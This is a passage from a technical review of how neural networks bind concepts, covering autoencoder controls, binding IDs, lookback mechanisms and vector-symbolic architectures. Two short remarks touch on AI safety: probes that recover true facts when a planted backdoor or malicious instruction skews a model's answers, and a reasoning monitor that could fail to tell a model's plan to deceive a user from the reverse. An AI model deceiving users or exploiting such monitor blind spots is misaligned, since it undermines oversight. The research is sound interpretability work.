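Two other studies did find a clear difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tested a version of their one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token features, for tokens such as *span* and *file*, and others they could make little sense of, which were active in seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as code. Heap and colleagues reply that this fits their own results for small models. Bricken and colleagues also trained their autoencoder on neuron activations, not on the residual stream, which contains the token's embedding directly.

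*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses chess, where the right features are known. It studies a transformer trained on 16 million games written as lists of moves. The model's input never includes the board position, but 99.8% of the moves it predicts are legal, and simple classifiers can recover the position from its activations. A chess position has 768 basic facts, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

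They used two measures, both scored from 0 to 1. Coverage finds the feature that best matches each fact and averages how good the matches are. Board reconstruction picks out features that are right at least 95% of the time about some fact, then uses them to predict the positions in new games. According to Shi and colleagues, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 on coverage for the trained model and 0.11 for one with random weights. On reconstruction, they scored 0.85 and 0.01.

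Heap and colleagues answer that chess differs from language. Words for rare concepts appear rarely, so sparse features of text tend to correspond to meaningful concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. That may be part of the explanation, but the two tests also measure different things. Whether there is a knight on f3 depends on the whole game so far, so a network has to compute it, and encoding the latest token isn't enough.

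The chess test needs controls too. Linear classifiers on a random model reached 0.89 for castling rights, because castling rights correlate with the move number and with how people write down moves. The dictionaries missed much of what the trained model represents, since linear classifiers on the same activations reached 0.98 on both measures.

### Random autoencoders on a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reversed the experiment by using a trained language model and making parts of the autoencoder random.

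The first test used artificial data with known features. Each data point was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and some directions appeared much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features, explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered directions were the most common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the other types found only 3 of the 3,200.

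This is a very crowded bundle. Even if all the correct directions were known, a simple dot-product lookup would give each active feature a score of about 1, with crosstalk of about 0.45. Only about a third of the 20 highest scores would belong to active features. Real activations have far more dimensions per active feature, so the low recovery rates may not carry over. The experiment still shows that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance even when most of its directions are wrong.

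For the second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google with 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream, and autoencoders with 73,728 features. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, while the encoder learns when to activate them. The researchers drew the directions to have the same covariance as real activations.
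- The soft-frozen decoder has directions that start random and can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, so training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these with an ordinary autoencoder on several measures. The probing test picks the single feature that best separates texts with some property, such as positive reviews, from other texts, and measures how accurately that feature classifies them (0.5 is guessing). The editing test swaps feature strengths between two words, such as *Paris* and *Tokyo*. Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

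| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise this as a near match between random and trained autoencoders, which score 0.87 and 0.90 on automatic explanation, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing. The random scores come from the best baseline for each measure. The probing score is from the frozen decoder and the editing score is from the soft-frozen one, and neither baseline is close to the trained autoencoders on both measures.

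The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any other direction that training favours, whereas random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02 with each other. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random starting point will almost never have a cosine of 0.8 or more with a true feature, but a soft-frozen direction can learn a lot about a feature without getting that close. When they raised the minimum cosine with the starting point to 0.95, the variance explained fell to 69% and the probing score to 0.64, though the editing score fell only to 0.68.

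The editing test can also give random and trained autoencoders similar scores when neither has much effect. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 on the target fact and 1 on the others, for an average of 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma, every autoencoder, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 because its edits changed little.

The frozen baselines are still a reason for caution. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that they get good probing scores because, among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given property by chance. The features are also computed from a trained language model's activations, so they can reflect what the model has learned. Similarly, the random projection of ResNet-50's features kept nearly all of the network's accuracy because training had already separated the classes. Heap and colleagues used networks with random weights, except for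 the learned embeddings in one version, so the two papers' results need different explanations.

### Features that come back

Another control is to retrain the autoencoder, changing only its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. With 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, the dictionaries shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

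In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature recurred across them. A feature counted as recurring in another autoencoder if that autoencoder's dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% recurred in 5% or fewer. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic explanations of the features could still score highly.

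The size of the dictionary may be one reason that single-token features do not recur, even though the token codes are the same each time. The dictionary had 16,384 features for GPT-2's 50,000 tokens, so each autoencoder had to leave out or combine many tokens, and different starting weights could lead to different choices. A larger dictionary might therefore make a random network look more stable.

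*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing every such finding with the same analysis of a randomised network. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. In the paper's own example, simple classifiers trained on the averaged activations of a randomly initialised BERT, an older language model, could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive. Averaging random token codes bundles the words in a review, so a classifier can pick up on words like *terrible* even if the network has computed nothing about sentiment.

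## How trained language models bind things together

Most studies of binding in language models change the activations and check whether the answers change as a hypothesis predicts, because a classifier can read things from a network's activations that the network never uses. They use simple texts, such as one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A model can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but the link between Bob and Thailand exists only in this text, so it must be in the activations, not the weights.

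If trained models used the algebra of hyperdimensional computing, one would expect four things:

- A single fixed operation joins every pair, and the same operation or its inverse takes every pair apart.
- One vector contains the whole pair, or a bundle of many pairs, so that a query with one member can extract the other.
- The codes that mark roles behave like random vectors, nearly orthogonal to one another and interchangeable.
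- Recall gets steadily worse as pairs are added, because of crosstalk, and a wrong answer is no more likely to come from a neighbouring pair than from a distant one.

### Changing one vector at a time

The main method is activation patching. Researchers run a model on two texts and save the vectors it computes. They then run the first text again, replace the vectors at one position with those from the second, and see how the answer changes.

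Suppose a text says that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, and researchers replace the model's vectors at *France* with its vectors at *Italy* from a text about two other people. If the model now places Alice in Rome and still places Bob in Bangkok, the vectors at that position encode the country, and Alice's link to the position doesn't depend on which country is there. The most informative experiments use texts for which competing explanations predict different answers.

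### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found this pattern in LLaMA 30B, a language model from Meta. They propose that the model gives each pair an abstract label, the binding ID, and adds a vector for that ID to both members of the pair:

*Alice* + *e*₀, *France* + *a*₀

*Bob* + *e*₁, *Thailand* + *a*₁

Here *e*₀ and *a*₀ are the person's and the country's versions of the same ID. They can be different vectors, as long as the model can match them. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches his, which is Thailand.

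We cannot observe *a*₀ or *a*₁ directly, but we can estimate their difference. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average at the first country. Because the countries were chosen at random, the countries' own contributions cancelled, leaving *a*₁ − *a*₀. Adding this difference to the vector at *France* and subtracting it from the vector at *Thailand* gives *France* + *a*₁ and *Thailand* + *a*₀. The hypothesis predicts that the model will now answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

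The table gives the share of answers that still agreed with the original text.

| Change to the vectors | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both restored the right answers because the IDs matched again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the change depends on the vector's direction.

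Transformers receive a code for each token's position, but the ID doesn't depend on this code either. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the codes so that the two people swapped positions, the model's answers hardly changed.

The IDs also have a geometry. New IDs made by adding and subtracting multiples of existing ones usually worked if the IDs of the two pairs were far enough apart. When the IDs were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing between the two pairs.

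Binding IDs from one task often worked in another. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with others. IDs estimated from the same task gave 88% accuracy, those from a task about coloured shapes 71%, and those from a task with biographies 47%. Random vectors gave 31%, about the same as guessing. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model, but they also describe a question-answering task in which a model uses a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

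Adding an ID is not binding in the hyperdimensional sense, because the pairings are lost when the vectors are summed. The sum of the four vectors for Alice, France, Bob and Thailand would contain the four words and the four ID vectors, and it would be the same if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. This is the superposition catastrophe again. Binding IDs work because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so *a*₀ stays in the same vector as *France*. This separation preserves the pairings, as multiplication does in Kanerva's records.

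### From labels to an ordered scale

If the model matches IDs, some measure of similarity should be high for a person and their own attribute, and low for a person and someone else's. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, searched for a small subspace where similarity follows this pattern in Tulu 2 13B, a model built on Llama 2. They used simple detectors to find names, countries, occupations and foods, then matched each attribute to the name with the highest binding similarity. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." their method can recover who does which job.

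They built the detectors from template sentences, but the method also worked on short stories and on Spanish translations of them, where it did nearly as well as asking the model directly. When a malicious instruction in the prompt, a planted backdoor or gender bias led the model to answer wrongly, the facts recovered by the method matched the text more often than the model's answers did. The IDs therefore also occur outside template sentences, although each text described only two people.

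The IDs have an order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama 2 7B texts that placed one object in each of seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They collected the vectors for the box named in the question and looked for the directions in which these vectors varied most. In the middle layers, the boxes' positions along one of these directions followed the order in which the text mentioned them.

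Moving the vector for Box Z one step along this direction changed the model's answer about the box's contents to *stone*, and two steps changed it to *map*. Further steps gave *map* again, then *string*, *watch* and *meat*, while the fourth object, a coat, never appeared. The direction is a continuous scale, so steps of a fixed size can land in one object's range twice or skip another's.

Adding filler words at the start of the text moves every token without changing the order of the boxes. The direction correlated strongly with a token's order and almost not at all with its absolute position. This agrees with Feng and Steinhardt's result on positions. They altered the position codes after the model had computed the vectors, so an order code already in the vectors would have moved with the vectors.

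Dai and colleagues also wrote texts in which the objects and boxes had no relation, such as one where an apple and a box are merely in different places. The order codes of the first object and the first box still matched. The direction therefore mainly records the order of mention, and the model uses it as a clue to what belongs together. Their experiments don't show how the model computes the order, because they examined only vectors in the question, not in the text before it.

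Hyperdimensional programs also record order, usually by shuffling a vector's coordinates, which gives first and second place unrelated codes. The model's codes for these two positions are similar, so they are more like the graded codes that practitioners use for quantities.

### Copying a pointer and following it

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole path from text to answer in Llama 3 70B and checked their account on two other models. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills his with beer, and then Carla fills hers with coffee. The model is then asked what Carla believes her container holds, and the right answer is *coffee*.

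One proposal is that the model marks each character, container and drink as first or second, then answers a question with two lookups, called lookbacks. Before each lookback, the model copies the same piece of information to two places. The copy next to the stored content serves as an address, and the copy at the end of the question serves as a pointer. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and copies the content stored there.

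The first lookup finds the right drink's number. The vector at *coffee* contains the drink's own number and copies of the numbers for Carla and her container. The question also mentions Carla and the container, so their numbers reach the final token, match those at *coffee* and retrieve "second drink". The second lookup uses "second drink" as a pointer to fetch the word *coffee*.

To test this, they replaced the vector at the final token with one from a second story in which Carla comes first and her drink is tea. Replacing it after layer 56 made the model answer *tea*, so by then the vector contained the word. Replacing it anywhere between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer *beer*, which is the first drink in the original story but the right answer to neither story. In those layers, then, the vector from the second story contains only "first drink". If it had contained the word itself,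 the model would have answered *tea*, and if replacing the vector had no effect, the model would have answered *coffee*.

To test the addresses, Prakash and colleagues also replaced the vectors at the two drinks with vectors for the same drinks from a story with the sentences in reverse order. This kept the words the same but exchanged their numbers. Between layers 33 and 38, the replacement made the model answer with the other drink.

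If one character can see the other's actions, the model uses a further lookup to combine what the two know. Patching both the sentence that says this and the question had an effect in layers 24 to 31, but patching either one alone did not. The lookup works only if the pointer and the address match. Similarly, swapping the people's IDs and the countries' IDs together restored the right answers.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that training would favour this arrangement because a model processes a story before it receives the question. It can't prepare every answer, but it can store addresses next to anything that may be needed later. Unlike unbinding a record, this only requires the pointer and the address to produce a high dot product after the attention head's learned matrices have transformed them, and the word stays at its own token until the head copies it.

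### Three ways to find the answer

Most of these experiments used two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 groups and tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion weights. They ran all ten of their tasks on two of the models and two tasks on the other seven.

They distinguish three mechanisms. The positional mechanism identifies the position of the group the question concerns, such as fourth, and retrieves the answer from there. The lexical mechanism retrieves the answer from the group that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

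A pair of texts can test whether the vector at the final token contains a position, a word or a pointer to the answer. The original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The second text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the vector at the final token of the original with the one from the second text. If the vector contains a position, here the second group, the model should answer *jam*. If it contains the word *Ann*, the model should answer *ale*, which Ann loves in the original. If it contains a pointer to the word *pie*, the model should answer *pie*. All three differ from *tea*, the answer without the replacement.

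With 20 groups, position alone determined the answer only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the answers. Most answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted came from groups close to the indicated position, so the model seems to have located that position only approximately.

The other two mechanisms make up for this, and which one matters more depends on where the answer is within its group. For "What does Tim love?", the answer comes after the name, so the vector at *tea* can contain a copy of *Tim*, which the lexical mechanism can find. For "Who loves tea?", the answer comes first. The model can attend only to earlier words, so the vector at *Tim* can't contain anything about tea, and the model relies on the reflexive pointer.

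A pointer to *pie* is hard to distinguish from the word *pie*, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text to make its answer *cod*, which doesn't appear in the original text. Patching at the layer just before retrieval did not make the model output *cod*, but patching one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, did. The earlier vector must have contained a pointer to something absent from the original text.

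They then built a formula that gives each group a score. The positional part is a bell curve centred on the indicated group, and the curve is wider when that group is in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive parts each add a fixed amount to a single group. When they fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B on one task, its predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. A purely positional account that put all its weight on one group scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely.

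Adding filler sentences between the groups, up to a total of 10,000 tokens, weakened the lexical mechanism and blurred the positional one further. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### A grid of entities and relations

A list of people and drinks needs only one label per pair, but ordinary text gives several attributes for each person, so a model also has to track which relation each attribute belongs to. In "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm. Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin," Perm and Berlin both belong to the second relation, current residence, but Perm belongs to the first person, Sean, and Berlin to the second, Jose.

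Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on texts of this kind from five subject areas. They took the layer 15 vector at each attribute and fitted a linear map to predict the order of the entity and the order of the relation. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. Plotted along the two main directions, the attributes formed a grid, with one axis for the entity and the other for the relation.

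To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions by analogy, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" To answer, the model has to work out that Perm stands for the second relation and Jose for the second entity, then find the attribute in that cell. It can't copy a phrase from the text. They moved the vector at an attribute towards 10,000 different points in the plane of the grid and measured how strongly the model favoured that attribute as the answer. The preference was strongest when the vector was in the attribute's own cell and weakened smoothly as the vector moved away.

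Shifting the vector for the example attribute by one relation also steered the query, lowering the score of the original answer and raising the score of the answer in the next cell. Strong disturbances within the grid's subspace reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbances in a random subspace had little effect.

A hyperdimensional program would multiply the entity's code by the relation's code to get a cell's address, giving each cell a vector unrelated to the others. In the language model's grid, neighbouring cells have similar addresses, because an address is roughly the sum of an entity part and a relation part. The addresses for cells (1, 1) and (2, 2) would therefore add up to roughly the same vector as those for (1, 2) and (2, 1), so the scheme, like binding IDs, depends on each address staying at its own token.

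### When training produces these mechanisms

A model may know the names of people and boxes from training, but models can also follow rules about arbitrary symbols. According to Li and Webb's *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), Yukang Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head that do this in pre-trained language models. Symbol abstraction heads turn tokens into abstract variables based on how those tokens relate to other tokens. Symbolic induction heads then predict the next variable, and retrieval heads turn that variable back into a token.

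Li and Webb asked what makes such mechanisms appear. They trained small networks from scratch to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens. Each problem contained one full example, of the form ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a new one. After *dog cat dog*, for instance, *sun hat* should continue with *sun*.

A 12-layer transformer trained on this task developed symbol abstraction heads in an early layer. At the third token of the example, these heads attended to the earlier token that matched it. Their output depended on the rule and very little on the tokens. Instead of developing the other two kinds of head, the network kept the two new tokens in separate subspaces and rotated them or not depending on the rule, so that the right token ended up where the output layer reads. Rotating a vector to change its role is close to the matrix form of binding.

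At the third token of the example, Li and Webb subtracted the average vector for one rule and added the average vector for the other. Their main measure, the flip rate, is the share of problems in which the network then gave the answer required by the other rule.

| What varied in training | Little diversity | More diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
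| Number of different tokens | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens that always play the same role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The result for 200 examples is weaker evidence than the last row, because those networks had only memorised their training set and also failed on new problems. The networks in the last row all solved new problems of the kind they had trained on. But if each token always played the same role in training, a network could rely on the token instead of the rule. When Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles, networks that had trained on 100 tokens with fixed roles failed, while networks that had trained on many more tokens still succeeded.

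Longer training could make up for a lack of diversity. With 50 or 100 tokens, the networks first found a solution based on token statistics, and the flip rate rose sharply long after their accuracy had levelled off. A much smaller two-layer transformer seems to have skipped this stage. When it first solved the task with 50 tokens, its flip rate was already 96%, compared with 0% for the 12-layer network.

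The architecture mattered less. Li and Webb also trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with layers of neurons and no attention. Its flip rate was 100%, although it took about twice as many training steps to solve the task.

The experiment was repeated with a binding task, in which *Alice friendly Bob tall Bob* should continue with *tall*. To flip the answer, the intervention subtracted the average vector for questions about the first pair at the question token and added the average for the second pair. These averages were estimated from half of the entities and tested on the rest. The flip rate was 100% for both the transformer and the MLP. The flip rate fell to 44% when every token served only as an entity or only as an attribute in training, and to 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens.

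This is good evidence that both networks identify which pair the question refers to before they produce the attribute, and that they can do so for new names, but it is weaker evidence that they bind in the same way. The two pairs always occupied the same places in the input, so a network could find the queried name's place and read the attribute next to it without adding an ID to either member of the pair. Li and Webb say it remains unclear how the MLP implements its mechanism.

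### What the algebra gets right

Trained models have general operations for pairing. One difference vector changes the ID of any country, and IDs from one task partly work in others. But the evidence doesn't point to a single operation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed three mechanisms to explain how models answer simple questions, and Feng and Steinhardt found a fourth candidate, direct binding. The mechanism also depends on the direction of the question, since the models relied mainly on the lexical mechanism for questions like "What does Tim love?" and on the reflexive mechanism for questions like "Who loves tea?" A model that multiplied *Tim* by *tea* and stored the product could answer both in the same way.

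A vector that contained a bundle of products would also be easy to read with a linear classifier. With *red* × *circle* + *blue* × *square*, a single dot product with *red* × *circle* shows whether there is a red circle. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports tests of several kinds of classifier on a summary token's vector, which represents an input containing several objects. Linear classifiers did worst. Quadratic ones, which can multiply pairs of components, did nearly as well as a four-layer neural network. This would be expected if the vector stored each object in a different slot, as matrix binding does, because a classifier would then have to check that *red* and *circle* are in the same slot. Other codes could also give this result, but a plain bundle of products would not need the quadratic step.

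The prediction that one vector holds the pairs has the least support. In binding IDs, lookbacks and the grid, the two members of a pair stay at different tokens, and the model links them by matching labels. This is closer to Kanerva's long-term memory, where an address retrieves contents stored elsewhere, than to his binding operation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested the prediction more directly with stories in which objects go in and out of seven boxes. Classifiers trained on the final token's vector in Llama 3.1 70B found no consistent record of what all the boxes contained.

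A single vector can still hold some structure. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers could tell who did what to whom in sentences about, for example, a doctor treating someone. They varied word order and construction so that a word's position did not reveal its role. In three models with 12 to 27 billion weights, linear classifiers were almost perfect on the full residual stream, even for pairs of people the classifiers had not seen in training. This agrees with McCoy and colleagues' success in editing a sentence's structure.

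Dawlah and colleagues also tested the classifiers on only a small part of the vector, whose directions correspond to words the model is likely to produce. Other researchers call this part the verbalizable workspace and have proposed using it to monitor a model's reasoning before it answers. The classifiers did worse on it than on a random subspace of the same size. Only one of the three models lost more binding when this part was removed than when a random subspace was removed. The workspace therefore behaves mostly like a plain bundle of concepts, and a monitor that read only this part could confuse a plan by the model to deceive the user with a plan by the user to deceive the model.

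Random codes fit only part of the evidence. An ID works for names and countries that weren't used to estimate it, so the fillers are interchangeable, as the algebra requires. One can also change an ID without disturbing the word it belongs to, so IDs and words must lie along nearly separate directions, as in a bundle. But unlike random hypervectors, the IDs occupy only a few dimensions and have an order, and random vectors don't work in their place. The model's attention heads compare particular learned directions, so a label outside those directions presumably has no effect on the match. IDs could also make trained models harder to interpret. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that an ID refers to something instead of describing it, so a search for meaningful features may turn up ID directions that correspond to nothing in the text.

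The errors look more like confusion between similar labels than like crosstalk between random codes. In the sequences that Frady and colleagues stored in random vectors, early and late symbols were equally easy to recover. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists, the positional mechanism was precise at both ends and imprecise in the middle, where answers clustered around the group it indicated. Graded labels would produce this pattern if neighbouring labels become harder to tell apart in the middle of a long list. However, these answers came from patching the vectors so that the three mechanisms pointed to different groups. In ordinary use all three point to the same group, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms can correct an imprecise position. A more direct test would measure errors without patching as lists grow and pairs become more alike, as Dhayalkar proposes.

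## Building a binding operation into a trained network

The language models in the previous section learned how to pair things. A designer can instead build a binding operation into a network and train the layers around it. The random codes and the operation stay fixed, and the trained layers turn images or text into vectors that suit them. Testing whether the binding itself helps requires comparing the network with an otherwise identical one that lacks it, and few papers do this.

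### Making convolution safe to invert

Gradient descent sends error signals backwards through every operation in a network, so binding and unbinding both have to behave well. Plate's circular convolution doesn't. Let *Aⱼ*, *Bⱼ*, *Pⱼ* and *Qⱼ* be the Fourier coefficients of four vectors *a*, *b*, *p* and *q*. A bundle of the pairs (*a*, *b*) and (*p*, *q*) has the coefficients *AⱼBⱼ* + *PⱼQⱼ*. Exact unbinding with *a* divides by *Aⱼ* and gives

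*Bⱼ* + *PⱼQⱼ*/*Aⱼ*

The second term is crosstalk, which is large where *Aⱼ* is small. A random vector of 1,000 components has about 500 independent Fourier coefficients with a typical size of 1, but the smallest is usually around 0.04. Dividing by it multiplies the noise by 25, and the derivative, which contains 1/*Aⱼ*², grows about 600-fold. Plate's approximate inverse avoids the division but doesn't correct the magnitudes. If a network binds ten random vectors in a row, a typical coefficient shrinks to about 0.06 while a few grow large.

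Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations*, solve this by rescaling every coefficient to magnitude 1:

π(*a*) = F⁻¹(*A*₁/|*A*₁|, *A*₂/|*A*₂|, …)

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. Dividing by a coefficient of magnitude 1 changes only an angle, so the crosstalk stays the same size. Plate called vectors with such coefficients unitary, and the projection can produce one from any vector whose coefficients are all nonzero. Ganesan and colleagues report that the projection made retrieval more than 100 times as effective.

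### Random codes for a very long list of labels

Ganesan and colleagues tested the idea on tasks with very many possible labels. An online shop, for example, may have 100,000 product tags, of which about ten apply to any one item. An ordinary output layer that computes a score for every tag from 512 numbers needs 51 million weights. Their method gives each label a random vector and trains the network to output a single vector of the same length. If the vectors have 400 components, the output layer needs about 205,000 weights.

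Two more random vectors, *p* and *m*, stand for "present" and "missing". The ideal output is

*s* = *p* × (sum of the codes of the labels that apply) + *m* × (sum of all the other codes)

with × for convolution. The second sum equals the total of all the codes, which needs computing only once, minus the first sum. The cost of training therefore depends on the ten labels that apply, not on the other 99,990. The loss unbinds the network's output with *p* and checks its cosine with the code of each correct label, and a single further cosine covers the missing labels.

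This loss never requires the network to output *s* itself, and *s* would be unreadable anyway. The sum of 100,000 random codes of length 1 has a length of about 316, so in 400 dimensions its crosstalk would be about 16 times as strong as the signal from one correct label. The algebra is useful here mainly as a way of writing the loss so that it takes little compute.

Without the projection, the networks did no better than random guessing. Fixed random label codes worked about as well as trainable ones, which is good evidence that random vectors are adequate as targets. The scheme was weakest on Amazon-670K, which has about 670,000 labels. The main experiments don't include a network that outputs the codes of the correct labels without *p* and *m*, so they don't show whether binding contributes anything. The saving applies mostly to training, because prediction still requires searching the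 codes of all the labels.

### Raven's matrices

*A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022) gave binding a larger role. Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test in which each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of panels with the last one blank, and the solver picks the missing panel from eight candidates. In the computer-generated versions, RAVEN and I-RAVEN, a rule governs each attribute of the shapes. For instance, the number of shapes in the third panel of each row may be the sum of the numbers in the first two.

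Hersche and colleagues gave every type, size, colour and position a random code of 512 components. The product of a shape's four codes represents that shape, and there are 6,600 possible products. ResNet-18, an image network, learns to turn a picture of a panel into the bundle of its shapes' products. Both the codes and the reasoning that follows are fixed.

The system represents the number 1 by a random vector *e*, the number 2 by *e* bound to itself, and so on. Binding the vectors for 2 and 3 then gives the vector for 5. To test the addition rule, the system binds the vectors for the first two panels of a row and compares the result with the vector for the third. If the image network assigns some probability to both two and three shapes in a panel, the panel's vector is a weighted sum of the vectors for 2 and 3, and one binding covers every combination of the possible numbers in the two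 panels.

The system solved 87.7% of RAVEN puzzles. SCL, a trained network with no built-in rules, scored half a point lower, and PrAE, which reasons by explicit symbolic search, scored 27.4 points lower. RAVEN has a flaw that lets a network find the answer from the eight candidates without looking at the grid. On I-RAVEN, which removes this flaw, the system scored 88.1%, 4.2 points above SCL and 17 above PrAE. These were records at the time, but networks trained without any vector algebra have since reported higher accuracy on both datasets. The system was also helped by training data that included the correct rule for every attribute as well as the answer.

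The speed comparison nearly isolates the effect of the algebra, because Hersche and colleagues gave both reasoning systems the true attributes of every shape. One rule requires the same three values to appear in every row in a different order. When the attribute is the set of occupied squares in a 3 × 3 grid, it has 511 possible values, and the rule can be applied in about 265 million ways. For 2,000 puzzles with this layout, PrAE's full search took 10.7 days and the vector system took 63 minutes, a factor of 244. PrAE was 97.5% accurate and the vector system 96.9%. A restricted version of PrAE's search took 10.8 hours but was less accurate.

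Listing all 265 million cases is a weak baseline, however, because an ordinary program could compute the sum over all triples exactly without hypervectors. For a given arrangement of the three values in the grid, the probability of a triple is a product of one factor per value, so the sum reduces to a few sums over the 511 values.

Binding also made it harder for the image network to generalise. When Hersche and colleagues withheld some combinations of attributes from training, the network could not recognise shapes with those combinations. The likely reason is that the product for a small red square is unrelated to the products for every other red or square shape, so nothing the network had learned helped it predict that product. This same property of binding keeps pairs distinct. Mixing sums of the attribute codes into the targets raised accuracy on new combinations to as much as 72%. The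 rules were also written by hand, and *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (2024) later showed how to learn them.

### Changing only the operator

In *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture*, Alam, Oberle and colleagues (2024) designed a binding operation specifically for trained networks. They replaced the Fourier transform in Plate's method with the Hadamard transform, which multiplies a vector by a matrix of +1s and −1s. When they also applied the transform to the inputs, the transforms cancelled out, leaving componentwise multiplication for binding and componentwise division for unbinding.

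For vectors of +1s and −1s, dividing is the same as multiplying, so this is Gayler's operation. For other values the two differ. Multiplying by 0.5 twice gives a quarter of the original, while multiplying by 0.5 and then dividing by 0.5 restores it. To avoid dividing by numbers near zero, Alam and colleagues draw each component from a narrow range around +μ or −μ, where μ is a fixed positive number.

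They then swapped only the operators in two existing systems. One is Ganesan and colleagues' method for long lists of labels. The other hides images from an untrusted server. A device binds the image to a random secret vector that it never reuses, the server runs most of the network on the result, and the device unbinds the output and finishes the computation. The first three columns below give the second system's accuracy. The last gives a score out of 100 for how highly the first system ranks the correct labels on EURLex-4K, a set of legal documents.

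| Binding operation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet | EURLex-4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular convolution | 78.2% | 48.8% | 41.0% | 77.2 |
| Matrix built from one of the vectors | 74.2% | 35.9% | 45.8% | 77.0 |
| Multiplication, codes of ±1 | 82.8% | 57.8% | 57.9% | 71.1 |
| Multiplication and division | 83.8% | 58.8% | 59.5% | 77.9 |

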